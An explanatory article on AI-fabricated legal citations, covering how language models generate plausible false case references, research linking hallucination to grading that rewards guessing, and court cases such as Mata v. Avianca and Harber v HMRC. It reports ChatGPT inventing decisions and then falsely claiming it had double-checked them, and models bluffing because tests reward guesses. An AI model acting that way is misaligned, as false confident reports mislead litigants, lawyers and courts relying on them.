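# Errors in AI-generated legal advice before courts and tribunals

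## Legal authority, and how a language model comes to state false law

A language model is a program trained to continue text, and ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Since 2023, judges in many countries have found that lawyers, and people representing themselves, had filed false legal arguments written by such programs. Some of these arguments cited decisions that no court ever made. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 such court matters, more than half of them from 2026. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for false content that a model states as fact. The problem has also reached tribunals, which decide disputes in a single field, such as tax or employment, and usually follow simpler procedures than courts.

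### What courts do with authority

A court decides a dispute by applying law to facts, and the parties have to show the judge the sources of that law. Lawyers use the word "authority" for any source a court may rely on, whether a statute, a regulation or an earlier decision. In common-law countries such as England, the United States, Canada and Australia, earlier decisions carry particular weight because judges made much of the law by deciding cases.

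The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two ways an earlier decision can bear on a new dispute. In an argument from precedent, the court follows the earlier decision because the two cases are the same for legal purposes, while in an argument from analogy it does so because they are similar. According to *Analogy & Metaphor* (2011), a bibliographic essay on a law blog, the doctrine of stare decisis makes a point of law settled by one court binding on other courts of equal or lower rank in its jurisdiction, and English courts follow the doctrine more strictly than American ones. The binding part is the holding, which is the court's answer to the legal question it had to settle. Side remarks and dissenting opinions do not bind.

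A decision from another country or a lower court may still persuade a judge. A judge in Ontario, for example, can adopt the reasoning of an English judgment but is free to reject it. In France, by contrast, precedents never bind the courts, according to a study quoted in Eisenberg's *Legal Reasoning*.

A false case can therefore do damage in a common-law court. A judge who believes it may rely on it to decide the dispute, and later courts may then follow that decision. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) equates inventing a citation, or misrepresenting what a cited decision holds, with pointing to made-up law in order to win.

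### How to read a citation

Lawyers refer to a decision by its citation, a short notation for where the text appears. A library guide from the University of Houston-Downtown explains the parts of one example, Curry v. State, 228 S.W.3d 292 (Tex. App.—Waco 2007).

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Curry v. State | Names of the parties |
| 228 | Volume |
| S.W.3d | Reporter: the South Western Reporter, third series |
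| 292 | Page on which the decision begins |
| Tex. App.—Waco | Court: the Texas Court of Appeals at Waco |
| 2007 | Year of the decision |

*How to Find a Case with the Citation* (William & Mary Law Library, 2024) defines a reporter as a series of books that collects court decisions in order of date. The South Western Reporter covers Texas and four other states. Citations to the United States Supreme Court leave out the court's name because the abbreviation "U.S." identifies its official reporter, as in Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S. 483 (1954). Lawyers often add a second page number, the pincite, for the exact page that supports their point.

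Many courts outside the United States also issue neutral citations, which do not depend on any publisher. ICLR's *Neutral Citation*, a guide from a publisher of English law reports, describes them as unique reference numbers that the court assigns. For example, [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin) is judgment number 1383 of 2025 from the Administrative Court of the High Court of England and Wales. A number in square brackets at the end gives the paragraph, so "at [59]" in an example from Inner Temple Library's *neutral citations* means paragraph 59.

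Anyone with an internet connection can check a citation. Google Scholar and CourtListener, a free collection of American decisions, both let users search by volume, reporter and page. A match shows that something is published at that citation, but a search with no results is less conclusive, because CourtListener's coverage is incomplete and free collections often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. Liu and colleagues note that those publishers can charge up to $100 for a single query. Checking is easier in Canada, where the free national database, CanLII, is generally complete for decisions after 2001. One Canadian tribunal has remarked that a simple search there is enough to check whether a case exists.

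### How a model writes a citation

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it. This stage is called pretraining. When someone asks the finished model a question, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment, selects a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps, none of which involves looking up a case.

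If a user asks for a decision holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit on a passenger's claim, a case name is likely to come next, so the model produces a surname, "v." and an airline. A volume number is likely to follow a case name, so the model adds one. It then adds a reporter, perhaps "F.3d" (the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts), a page number, and a court and year in parentheses. Each step follows the pattern of genuine citations, but no step ensures that the name and numbers belong to the same case.

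A New York lawyer made nearly this request, and ChatGPT produced Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, found that no such decision exists. That page of the Federal Reporter belongs to J.D. v. Azar, which a different appeals court decided. The citation looks correct because the abbreviations are right, the airline is real, and the court hears such appeals. Readers can judge a citation's form without looking up the case, but form is also what a model learns best.

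In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examine why a language model learns form better than fact. They argue that it can learn recurring patterns such as grammar and spelling from examples, because each new example confirms the last. A one-off detail such as a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date was missing from the training text, the model cannot work it out from other birthdays. Because the model is built to continue text, it will still follow "was born on" with a date.

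An earlier version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contains the same argument as a theorem. It starts from a sorting task. Half the items are true statements from the training text, half are plausible falsehoods picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem then ties bad sorting to false writing:

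err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, err_sort is the share of items it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The middle term is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one. So on facts that the model cannot sort, it must write falsehoods at about twice the rate of its sorting errors. In a simplified setting, the rate of hallucination is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

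Kalai and colleagues write about birthdays and dissertation titles, not case law. But the page on which a little-known appeal begins is the same kind of fact, with far more room for error, because the Federal Reporter's third series has more than 900 volumes and page numbers within a volume can exceed 1,200. One would expect a model to cite Brown v. Board of Education correctly, because lawyers cite it constantly, but to make errors with an ordinary ruling that the training text mentions once. The theorem assumes error-free training text, so correcting errors in the text would not remove the problem.

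### Why the model does not decline to answer

The theorem applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Developers then train it further, in part to make it more truthful, and a model can in principle learn to write "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom do so because of how developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a one-in-ten chance of naming the right case therefore scores a tenth of a point on average if it guesses, and nothing if it declines to answer. Students learn to bluff in written exams for the same reason. The 2025 paper examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

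The 2026 paper compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy score was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined often and made far fewer errors. To discourage guessing, the paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and a blank scores zero, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent.

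Most of the researchers behind this account worked at OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, and the account is in one respect convenient for the company because it places the blame on tests used across the whole field. The arithmetic is still sound, but it cannot show how much of any one model's guessing comes from test scores and how much from other causes, such as developers' wish for products that seem helpful. Some researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects this, arguing that a model can abstain.

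Demir tested whether language models abstain on legal questions when none of the answers offered is right. Each question gave a passage from an American judgment and five possible holdings for the case it cited, with "none" as a sixth option. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none" the correct answer. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. All six were small or inexpensive models running with little or no reasoning, so the best systems may do better or worse. The results are nonetheless consistent with the grading argument.

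### Asking again, and searching first

The lawyer in Mata asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. The reply was that it "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. ChatGPT produced this reply the same way it had produced the citation, by predicting likely text without any search, so it was not independent evidence that the case existed. The conversation already contained the case's name and a summary of it, which made agreement a likely continuation.

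Less direct questions give some evidence of whether a source is real. Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, questioned models about books and articles they had cited. The models, including GPT-4, often gave a different list of authors each time for invented works, but often recalled the authors correctly for real ones. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a related method, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced errors, but it also lost some correct answers. Consistency of this kind can raise or lower suspicion, but a lawyer who wants to know whether a decision exists has to check the law reports.

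Retrieval-augmented generation searches a document collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. A citation can then come from a stored judgment, which makes pure invention less likely. But the search may miss the governing decision, and the model may misread the passage it receives. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. Law is also hard to search, because the right source depends on exceptions, the rank of the court and how later courts treated a decision. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, conclude from published tests that retrieval reduces wrong answers in legal research tools but does not eliminate them.

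### The kinds of error

Liu and colleagues sorted citation errors into five types drawn from real court filings. The examples in the table also come from filings, except the wrong page reference, which the researchers constructed.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. |
| Mismatched case name | A lawyer cited Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs. with the database number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to Dolberry v. Jakob. |
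| Wrong page reference | A brief gives page 511 of volume 830 of the Federal Reporter for a passage that stands on page 514. |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff put words about courts' power to "police themselves" in quotation marks and cited Chambers v. NASCO. The quoted sentence is not in that decision. |
| Misrepresented content | A lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin on what a plaintiff must prove about the wording of a defamatory statement. The decision does not deal with the point. |

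One citation can contain several kinds of error. A fabricated citation refers to a decision or rule that does not exist. Misrepresented authority is a real decision or statute cited for something it does not say. Misrepresentation takes longer to expose because someone has to read and understand the source. In tests by Liu and colleagues, most AI checkers caught the large majority of non-existent cases, but none reliably caught wrong page references.

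Two further errors can pass a citation check. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. It is 60, because a federal agency is a party. If a model answers "yes, 30 days", it has misstated the deadline, and there is no citation to check. If it answers "30 days" and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, the rule is real and does set a 30-day limit for civil appeals, but that limit applies to disputes between private parties. This is correct law applied to the wrong question, the error at issue in Khan v Aldi (2026). A reader on day 40 might give up an appeal that still had 20 days to run. A private litigant wrongly told 60 days could file up to a month late.

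An answer may show the same weakness by relying on a rule that a legislature has since amended, applying another state's law, or presenting a dissenting opinion as binding. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore propose checking each claim in an answer against its source, by asking whether the source exists, supports the claim, applies to the facts, is current and has the legal force that the answer gives it. They tried the scheme on 18 answers they wrote themselves. These show that a cited source can exist and still fail the other tests, but they do not measure how often real systems produce such answers.

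New York's Rule 3.3 prohibits lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court. In England, the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes, lawyers cannot delegate the duty to verify the authorities they rely on. In American federal courts, Rule 11, which Castel applied in Mata, also covers self-represented litigants, people who conduct a case without a lawyer. Under that rule, anyone who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it.

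## Mata v. Avianca (2023): invented cases filed by lawyers

Roberto Mata brought an ordinary injury claim against the airline Avianca, and his lawyers answered a motion to dismiss by citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined them $5,000 on 22 June 2023 (678 F. Supp. 3d 443). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the case as the first high-profile one of its kind. By June 2026, other courts had cited Castel's opinion more than 260 times.

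### A claim filed too late

On 27 August 2019, Mata was flying from El Salvador to New York when an Avianca employee struck his left knee with a metal serving cart. The Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty, governs injuries on international flights. Under Article 35(1), the right to damages "shall be extinguished" unless the passenger sues within two years of arrival (quoted by the Ninth Circuit, 2016, in a suit against KLM).

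Mata first sued in a New York state court in July 2020, well within the two-year limit. But Avianca had filed for bankruptcy that May, and in the United States a bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the debtor (the "automatic stay"). The two sides dropped the first suit in January 2022, after the airline had emerged from bankruptcy, and Mata filed a new one on 2 February, five months after the two-year limit had expired. Avianca moved the case to federal court and in January 2023 asked the judge to dismiss it because it was filed too late.

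LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), the filing that caused the trouble, argued in response that New York's three-year limit for negligence claims applied instead of the treaty's two-year limit. It also argued that the stay had "tolled" the two-year period, meaning the clock stopped while the airline was bankrupt.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York had already rejected the tolling argument in *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), holding that American Airlines' bankruptcy did not give a passenger who had flown to Jamaica extra time to sue. Rule 11 permitted Mata's lawyers to argue that *Ireland* was wrong, but they did not mention the case.

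### What the lawyer asked for

Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, researched and wrote the filing. He had practised for about 30 years, by his own account only in state courts. The firm did not subscribe to Westlaw or LexisNexis, and its account with another research service, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal decisions. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and family members and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

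*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) quotes several of the prompts. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Convention. ChatGPT described the treaty and the stay in general terms, said the answer depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued, and then said that a bankruptcy filing does toll the period. It named no decisions. Schwartz next asked for case law "in support", then for "specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had tolled the limitations period, and then for more cases. ChatGPT responded by describing cases that do not exist.

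Schwartz did not ask in any of these prompts whether the argument was right or whether any court had rejected it, so the likely output was always a decision in Mata's favour. He was also using the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, and models' error rates have changed since.

The filing of 1 March 2023 cited seven decisions that do not exist as cited. Four of them were cited to federal reporters, and the court recorded in its opinion what those pages actually contain.

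| Decision as cited | Point it was meant to support | Decision printed there |
|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | A bankruptcy stay stops the Montreal Convention's two-year clock | J.D. v. Azar (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | The same, under the earlier Warsaw Convention | Miccosukee Tribe v. United States (11th Cir. 2008) |
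| Miller v. United Airlines, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | The same, under the Warsaw Convention | Greenleaf v. Garlock (3d Cir. 1999) |
| Peterson v. Iran Air, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | Passengers may bring such claims in state courts | United States v. ISS Marine Services (D.D.C. 2012) |

The other three, Shaboon v. Egyptair, Martinez v. Delta Airlines and Estate of Durden v. KLM, supposedly came from state courts in Illinois, Texas and Georgia.

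The citations in the table are nearly right. Every volume number fits the year, and two citations also fit the court. The Peterson citation is wrong only in the case name, because another decision of the same court begins on that page. Anyone who checked only whether the citation led to a real decision would have accepted it.

### The checks that failed

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for "flow" and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. Schwartz searched for the full text of Varghese and could not find it. His testimony does not make clear whether he searched before the March filing or only before the next one, in April.

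Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not locate most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's points. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, quotes their passage on Zicherman. The lawyers had found a Supreme Court decision of that name, but it dated from 1996, had reached the Court from a different appeals court and did not deal with time limits.

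LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and assumed that ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere hard to reach. He recalled thinking, "Maybe it's unpublished", but the citation for Varghese gave the volume and page where it had supposedly been published.

The court ran its own search and could not find several of the cases either. On 11 and 12 April Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions, and warned in the first order that failure to comply would end the case. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on vacation, when in fact it was Schwartz who was away.

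On 25 April the lawyers filed eight attachments. In *Affidavit*, LoDuca (2023) stated that six of the opinions might be incomplete because they were "only what is made available by online database". LoDuca did not name the database, and all six texts came from ChatGPT. Willison noticed that five attachments were scanned screenshots with an arrow from ChatGPT's page still visible. LoDuca also admitted being unable to find Zicherman, but did not explain how the March filing came to quote a long passage from it.

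In late May 2023, Willison tried to get ChatGPT to expand the Varghese citation into a full decision. It sometimes wrote a realistic summary and sometimes replied that it could find no information about the case. Willison had trouble getting the longer text without such warnings, and so suspected that the lawyers had produced it deliberately to cover up an honest first mistake. The experiment is weak evidence of what Schwartz saw, because it took place three months after his research and ChatGPT may have changed in between.

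Avianca's lawyers looked up the docket numbers on two of the attachments and found unrelated cases. The court then asked the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that had supposedly decided Varghese, about the case. The clerk confirmed that no party of that name had appeared there since its electronic filing system began in 2010. In *Order to Show Cause*, Castel (2023) called the situation "an unprecedented circumstance" and summoned LoDuca to explain it.

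Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it answered that it was. According to the transcript in the AI Incident Database, it also claimed to have double-checked and described the other cases as real. Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked. His affidavit of 25 May presented the answers as an assurance that had misled him, which implies that he asked before filing. On 6 June he stated that he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already doubted the case, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. He gave no date for the exchange. He may therefore have asked only after filing the fake cases, contrary to the popular story that a chatbot's reassurance led him to file them.

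### What a reader could have caught in Varghese

The March filing quoted only a passage from Varghese, but the passage contained a clue that the case was invented. It attributed a sentence about why Congress had enacted the Montreal Convention to El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng, a real Supreme Court decision. That sentence is not in Tseng, which the Court decided in January 1999, before the treaty was adopted in May of that year.

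The longer text that the lawyers filed in April had a docket number, the names of three real judges and a discussion of the automatic stay, but its story changes partway through. It begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, who complains that an airline refused to let him board an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. After losing in the lower court, he files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy (liquidation) as a tactic, but later he is in Chapter 13 (a repayment plan). The airline also goes bankrupt, in China. Arbitration comes up abruptly, many quotation marks are unpaired, and the text breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

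A lawyer might also have asked why the passenger's bankruptcy mattered. The stay halts suits against a debtor, so it would not have stopped a bankrupt passenger from suing an airline. A lawyer could have spotted this by reading the text carefully, without searching a database.

A few searches would have turned up more signs that Varghese was fake. Its docket number belongs to another case, Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General. One of its three listed judges, Patrick Higginbotham, sits on a different appeals court, which is suspicious but weak evidence, since federal judges sometimes sit on other courts as visitors. The Mata opinion discusses twelve authorities cited in Varghese. Six do not exist as cited, and the other six are real decisions that do not support the claims they are cited for. In re Rimstat, for example, concerns Rule 11 sanctions for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss bankruptcy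 stays.

The other invented cases had similar faults. Miller applied a treaty on international travel to the 1991 crash of a United Airlines flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. Peterson, spelled "Petersen" in the April attachment, confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cited itself as precedent. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records ten fabricated and seven misrepresented authorities in the case.

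### The legal basis of the penalty

Castel began the opinion by saying there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, and compared this to getting help from junior colleagues and research databases. The lawyers did wrong by filing invented decisions without checking them and then standing by them after the other side and the court questioned them.

An invented decision is neither existing law nor a reason to change it, so an argument based on one breaks Rule 11. Since 1993 the rule has also covered "later advocating" an argument, so a lawyer who learns that a filing is baseless and keeps relying on it breaks the rule again. Mata's lawyers never withdrew the March filing.

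The court also had to find bad faith, because the judge had raised the matter himself. When an opponent asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing, and a court may then penalise conduct that was merely unreasonable. The lawyer gets no such period when a judge raises sanctions, so the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, requires proof of subjective bad faith. Courts can infer it from "conscious avoidance", meaning that the lawyer knew a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

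Schwartz said in his defence that he could not imagine a website inventing cases. That is believable for the first filing, since ChatGPT was only a few months old and he had never used it before. It is much harder to believe for the April filing, because by then he had read Avianca's reply, had failed to find Varghese, and had understood from the judge's orders that the court could not find the cases either. He submitted the text anyway and did not mention the failed search. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would only have been unreasonable, and inferred bad faith from Schwartz's silence about the search. It also counted against Schwartz that he had described ChatGPT as a "supplement" to his research when it was the only source of his arguments, and that he had changed his account of when he questioned it. LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing both documents without checking them and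 by lying about the vacation.

This reasoning relies heavily on what the lawyers did after the first warning. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

The two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable for the $5,000 penalty, which went to the court. Rule 11 limits a penalty to what will deter repetition, and Judge Castel took into account the lawyers' remorse, their clean disciplinary records, the bad publicity and the training the firm had arranged. Avianca had not asked for its legal expenses. The lawyers also had to send the opinion to Mata and to each judge named as author in the fake decisions. Castel declined to order apologies, reasoning that a compelled apology is not sincere, but the lawyers included them anyway. Above the Law's *ChatGPT Lawyers Get Slap On The Wrist From Court* (2023) noted that the judge did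 not refer them for discipline on his own initiative. American courts have since imposed far larger penalties, as in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky.

Mata lost the case the same day, as Legal Dive reported. In a separate order, Castel held that a plaintiff has no claim under the Convention without suing within two years, so a bankruptcy stay cannot extend the period.

### The fake decision in Westlaw and Lexis

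Invented cases can slip back into legal documents. The first version of the brief defending Schwartz and the firm against sanctions listed three of the fake decisions in its table of authorities, and their counsel had to correct it.

The judge attached the text of the fake Varghese decision to the opinion as an appendix, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both processed the appendix as ordinary text and added links to the citations in it. Within a few days, both companies had added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image of the document, so readers could still see the fake decision but its citations no longer worked as links.

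Both services now put a notice on any decision that discusses such material. Westlaw's notice warns of "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools", and says the citations remain in the official record but have no links. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", marked with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. It also planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see the type of error, such as a fictional case name with a real citation or a fictional quotation from a real case.

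The missing links matter because invented citations often point to real pages. UNC Law Library found that Lexis and Westlaw had occasionally linked a fake case to the genuine decision at the same citation, which could make the fake look authentic. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had its earlier warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw had a notice on 797. By then, only one other court had cited Varghese, when it disciplined a lawyer in a 2026 decision and described the danger of invented cases.

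## Harber v HMRC (2023): invented cases filed by a taxpayer without a lawyer

Felicity Harber sold a property and did not tell HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, that she owed capital gains tax on it. HMRC charged her a penalty of £3,265.11. She appealed without a lawyer and gave the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, a list of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had won, but none of them exists. The tribunal rejected her appeal on 4 December 2023 but did not punish her for the list ([2023] UKFTT 1007 (TC)).

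### A list of helpful decisions

A taxpayer can escape this kind of penalty by showing a "reasonable excuse" for the failure. Harber cited her mental health, and also argued that she had not known the law and could not reasonably have been expected to know it. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, had already accepted in Perrin v HMRC (2018) that ignorance of the law can sometimes be an excuse if it was objectively reasonable in the taxpayer's circumstances.

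Harber's document gave a name, a date and a short summary for each of the nine decisions, but no full text or reference number. HMRC could not find any of them. When the tribunal asked whether a program such as ChatGPT had written them, Harber said it was possible, because "a friend in a solicitor's office" had prepared the list for her. She was therefore in much the same position as LoDuca in Mata, who signed a colleague's research without looking up the cases, except that LoDuca was an experienced lawyer who knew how to look them up.

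Harber then asked how the tribunal could be sure that HMRC's cases were genuine. Judge Anne Redston and the other panel member explained that HMRC had supplied complete copies of the decisions it cited, and that anyone could read them on free public websites, including the tribunal's own. Harber had not known that these sites existed.

### How the tribunal recognised the inventions

The main evidence that the cases were invented was that nobody could find them on the tribunal's website or any other legal site. The tribunal was looking for its own decisions, whereas in Mata a federal court had to ask another court's clerk about Varghese. Harber's admission that AI might have written the list was further evidence.

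The summaries did not fit her case well, either. All but one concerned penalties for filing a tax return late, while HMRC had penalised Harber for failing to notify it that she owed tax. A lawyer would have looked first for cases about the right penalty. Appeals about late returns are common, so a program that predicts likely text could easily produce them when asked about tax penalties and reasonable excuses.

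The tribunal also noticed that six of the nine summaries used the American spelling "favor", which would be odd in a British decision, and that identical phrases kept recurring. Redston compared these signs with the flaws Castel had found in Varghese, and with a warning from the regulator of English solicitors that language models can produce "highly plausible but incorrect results".

Spelling and repetition are weak evidence on their own. An American could have summarised real British cases, and a model can write British English if asked. The clues were useful because the failed searches also suggested that the cases were invented.

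### Why she was not penalised

The tribunal accepted that Harber did not know the cases were false or how to check them. Her case therefore lacked the bad faith that Castel had found in Mata. She still had to pay the tax penalty because the tribunal applied the genuine law on reasonable excuse and found that she did not have one.

Redston acknowledged that false cases probably do less damage in an appeal like this than in most litigation, because the law on reasonable excuse is settled and the result depends mainly on the taxpayer's circumstances. But the tribunal still considered the list harmful. Investigating it had used public money and left HMRC and the tribunal less time for other people waiting for appeals. The tribunal also adopted Castel's concern that invented judgments promote cynicism, in this case about precedent.

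### Losing the argument, with no further penalty

Many courts and tribunals have also disregarded the false material and decided the case on the real law. A well-known Canadian example came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, including those in condominiums (called "strata" buildings in the province). Robert and Michelle Geismayr had bought a unit with a sleeping loft that the previous owner had built without permission. They asked the tribunal to make the owners' corporation approve it.

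In *Geismayr v. The Owners, Strata Plan KAS 1970* (2025), a couple cited ten decisions in which courts had supposedly stopped a corporation from forcing an owner to remove alterations. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that nine do not exist. The tenth name, Jordison, belongs to a real dispute with three published decisions from 2013, none of them about unauthorised alterations. The couple listed their source as a "Conversation with Copilot", Microsoft's chatbot.

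The tribunal member, Peter Mennie, dismissed the claim without imposing a penalty or criticising the couple. He found that the law was "very different than what Copilot reported". Under several real decisions, owners cannot reasonably expect approval after the fact, and the Geismayrs had bought the unit knowing that the corporation had already refused it. If they had looked up the ten cases, they might have learned before the hearing how weak their position was.

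Marc Gunnarsson, a web developer, also filed invented cases without a lawyer. He had claimed pandemic grants meant for the self-employed while working through his own company, and HMRC wanted £12,918 back, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer's failed appeal against HMRC*. The First-tier Tribunal had let him keep the first grant because he honestly believed he qualified, and HMRC appealed.

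Gunnarsson filed his written argument on 20 May 2025, the day before the hearing. It cited three decisions that HMRC could not find in either public databases or its own. When HMRC challenged him, he filed a new version without those decisions the same day, and at the hearing he accepted that he had used AI.

Each invented decision supported a weak point in Gunnarsson's case. In "Patel", a tribunal had supposedly taken a claimant's reasonable belief into account, and in "Kamran", a tribunal had supposedly treated the claimant's work before and after the claim as one continuing trade. Jones and Tilakapala (2025) ruled against him on both points in *HMRC v Gunnarsson final decision*, because the scheme's rules contain no provision about belief and a company is legally a different person from the director who owns it.

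The two judges did not consider Gunnarsson "highly culpable". He had no legal training and did not owe the court a lawyer's professional duties. He was also short of time, and may not have realised that the cases were fictitious rather than just unreliable. The judges quoted official guidance for judges from April 2025, which says that a chatbot may be the only help some litigants have. But they held that people without lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file, and warned that the Upper Tribunal could impose sanctions in a suitable case.

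A later appellant in Harber's tribunal, a former restaurateur named Rafique, came closer to punishment than Harber did. Rafique's filings contained invented citations and real case names attached to the wrong propositions, and City AM's *Tax judge criticises 'fabricated AI cases' cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that nobody had checked them. The tribunal considered referring Rafique for contempt of court. According to Ross Martin's *AI hallucinates at the FTT again*, it decided against this because there was no evidence that Rafique knew AI could invent cases, or that relying on them could be contempt. It gave an express warning instead, and a litigant who has been warned would find it hard to use the same excuse again.

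Mild outcomes like these are common. Charlotin's database has 30 entries for self-represented litigants dated between 19 and 29 May 2026, most of them American. Fourteen ended in a warning or a reprimand, and eight show no sanction. Only three litigants had to pay money, and the largest sum was $1,000. The other five outcomes include a partly struck brief and an order to certify every future filing. The sample is small, covers less than two weeks, and leaves out the most common loss, which is losing the case.

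### Four outcomes in one court

The response can vary a lot within one court, as it has in the Federal Court of Canada. That court mostly hears disputes with the federal government, such as those over immigration and benefits. Since December 2023, it has required parties, with or without a lawyer, to declare AI-generated content in their filings.

Erin Gray did not make that declaration when she challenged a decision that she had not qualified for pandemic benefits. Two of the five cases in her written argument did not exist. In the Federal Court's *Gray v. Attorney General of Canada* (2026), Justice Angus Grant wrote that her reliance on AI was not "innocuous", since it had put invented case law before the court. The government won and asked for its costs, but Grant refused because Gray was an individual taxpayer who had used her right to a review in good faith.

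Marie Pia Fazio's case was similar. Canadian Lawyer's *Marie Pia Fazio v. CRA* describes it as a challenge to the Canada Revenue Agency over emergency benefits. On 21 May 2026 the court ordered Fazio to pay C$100 in costs. Charlotin's entry lists one fabricated item, classed as "other" rather than case law.

On the same day, the court struck from the record a memorandum with six invented cases that Maryia Sinkova had filed in a dispute with the immigration minister. The entry lists no financial penalty, but losing a memorandum, which is a party's written argument, can matter far more than paying C$100.

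Munchang Choi had received both kinds of sanction a year earlier, in a dispute with a former employer, Lloyd's Register Canada. Schofield (2025), in *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute*, reports that Justice Simon Fothergill removed Choi's motion record, the bundle of documents supporting a request to the court, and ordered C$500 in costs over a single citation, "Fontaine v Canada, 2004 FC 1777". Choi told the Federal Court that AI had not invented it, and that he had meant to cite a real 2012 Ontario decision with a similar name but had written the reference wrongly. He also asked for leniency because he had no lawyer and had mental health problems.

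| Case | False material | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gray (March 2026) | Two cases | No costs order |
| Fazio (May 2026) | One item, not a case | C$100 in costs |
| Choi (July 2025) | One case | Motion record removed, C$500 in costs |
| Sinkova (May 2026) | Six cases | Memorandum removed |

The number of invented cases does not explain these results, since Choi had half as many as Gray and fared worse. Judges have wide discretion over costs, and Grant was plainly sympathetic to someone who had misunderstood a complicated benefit. A litigant who files a false case in this court cannot easily predict whether they will lose nothing or lose their whole written argument.

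### When the litigant already knew

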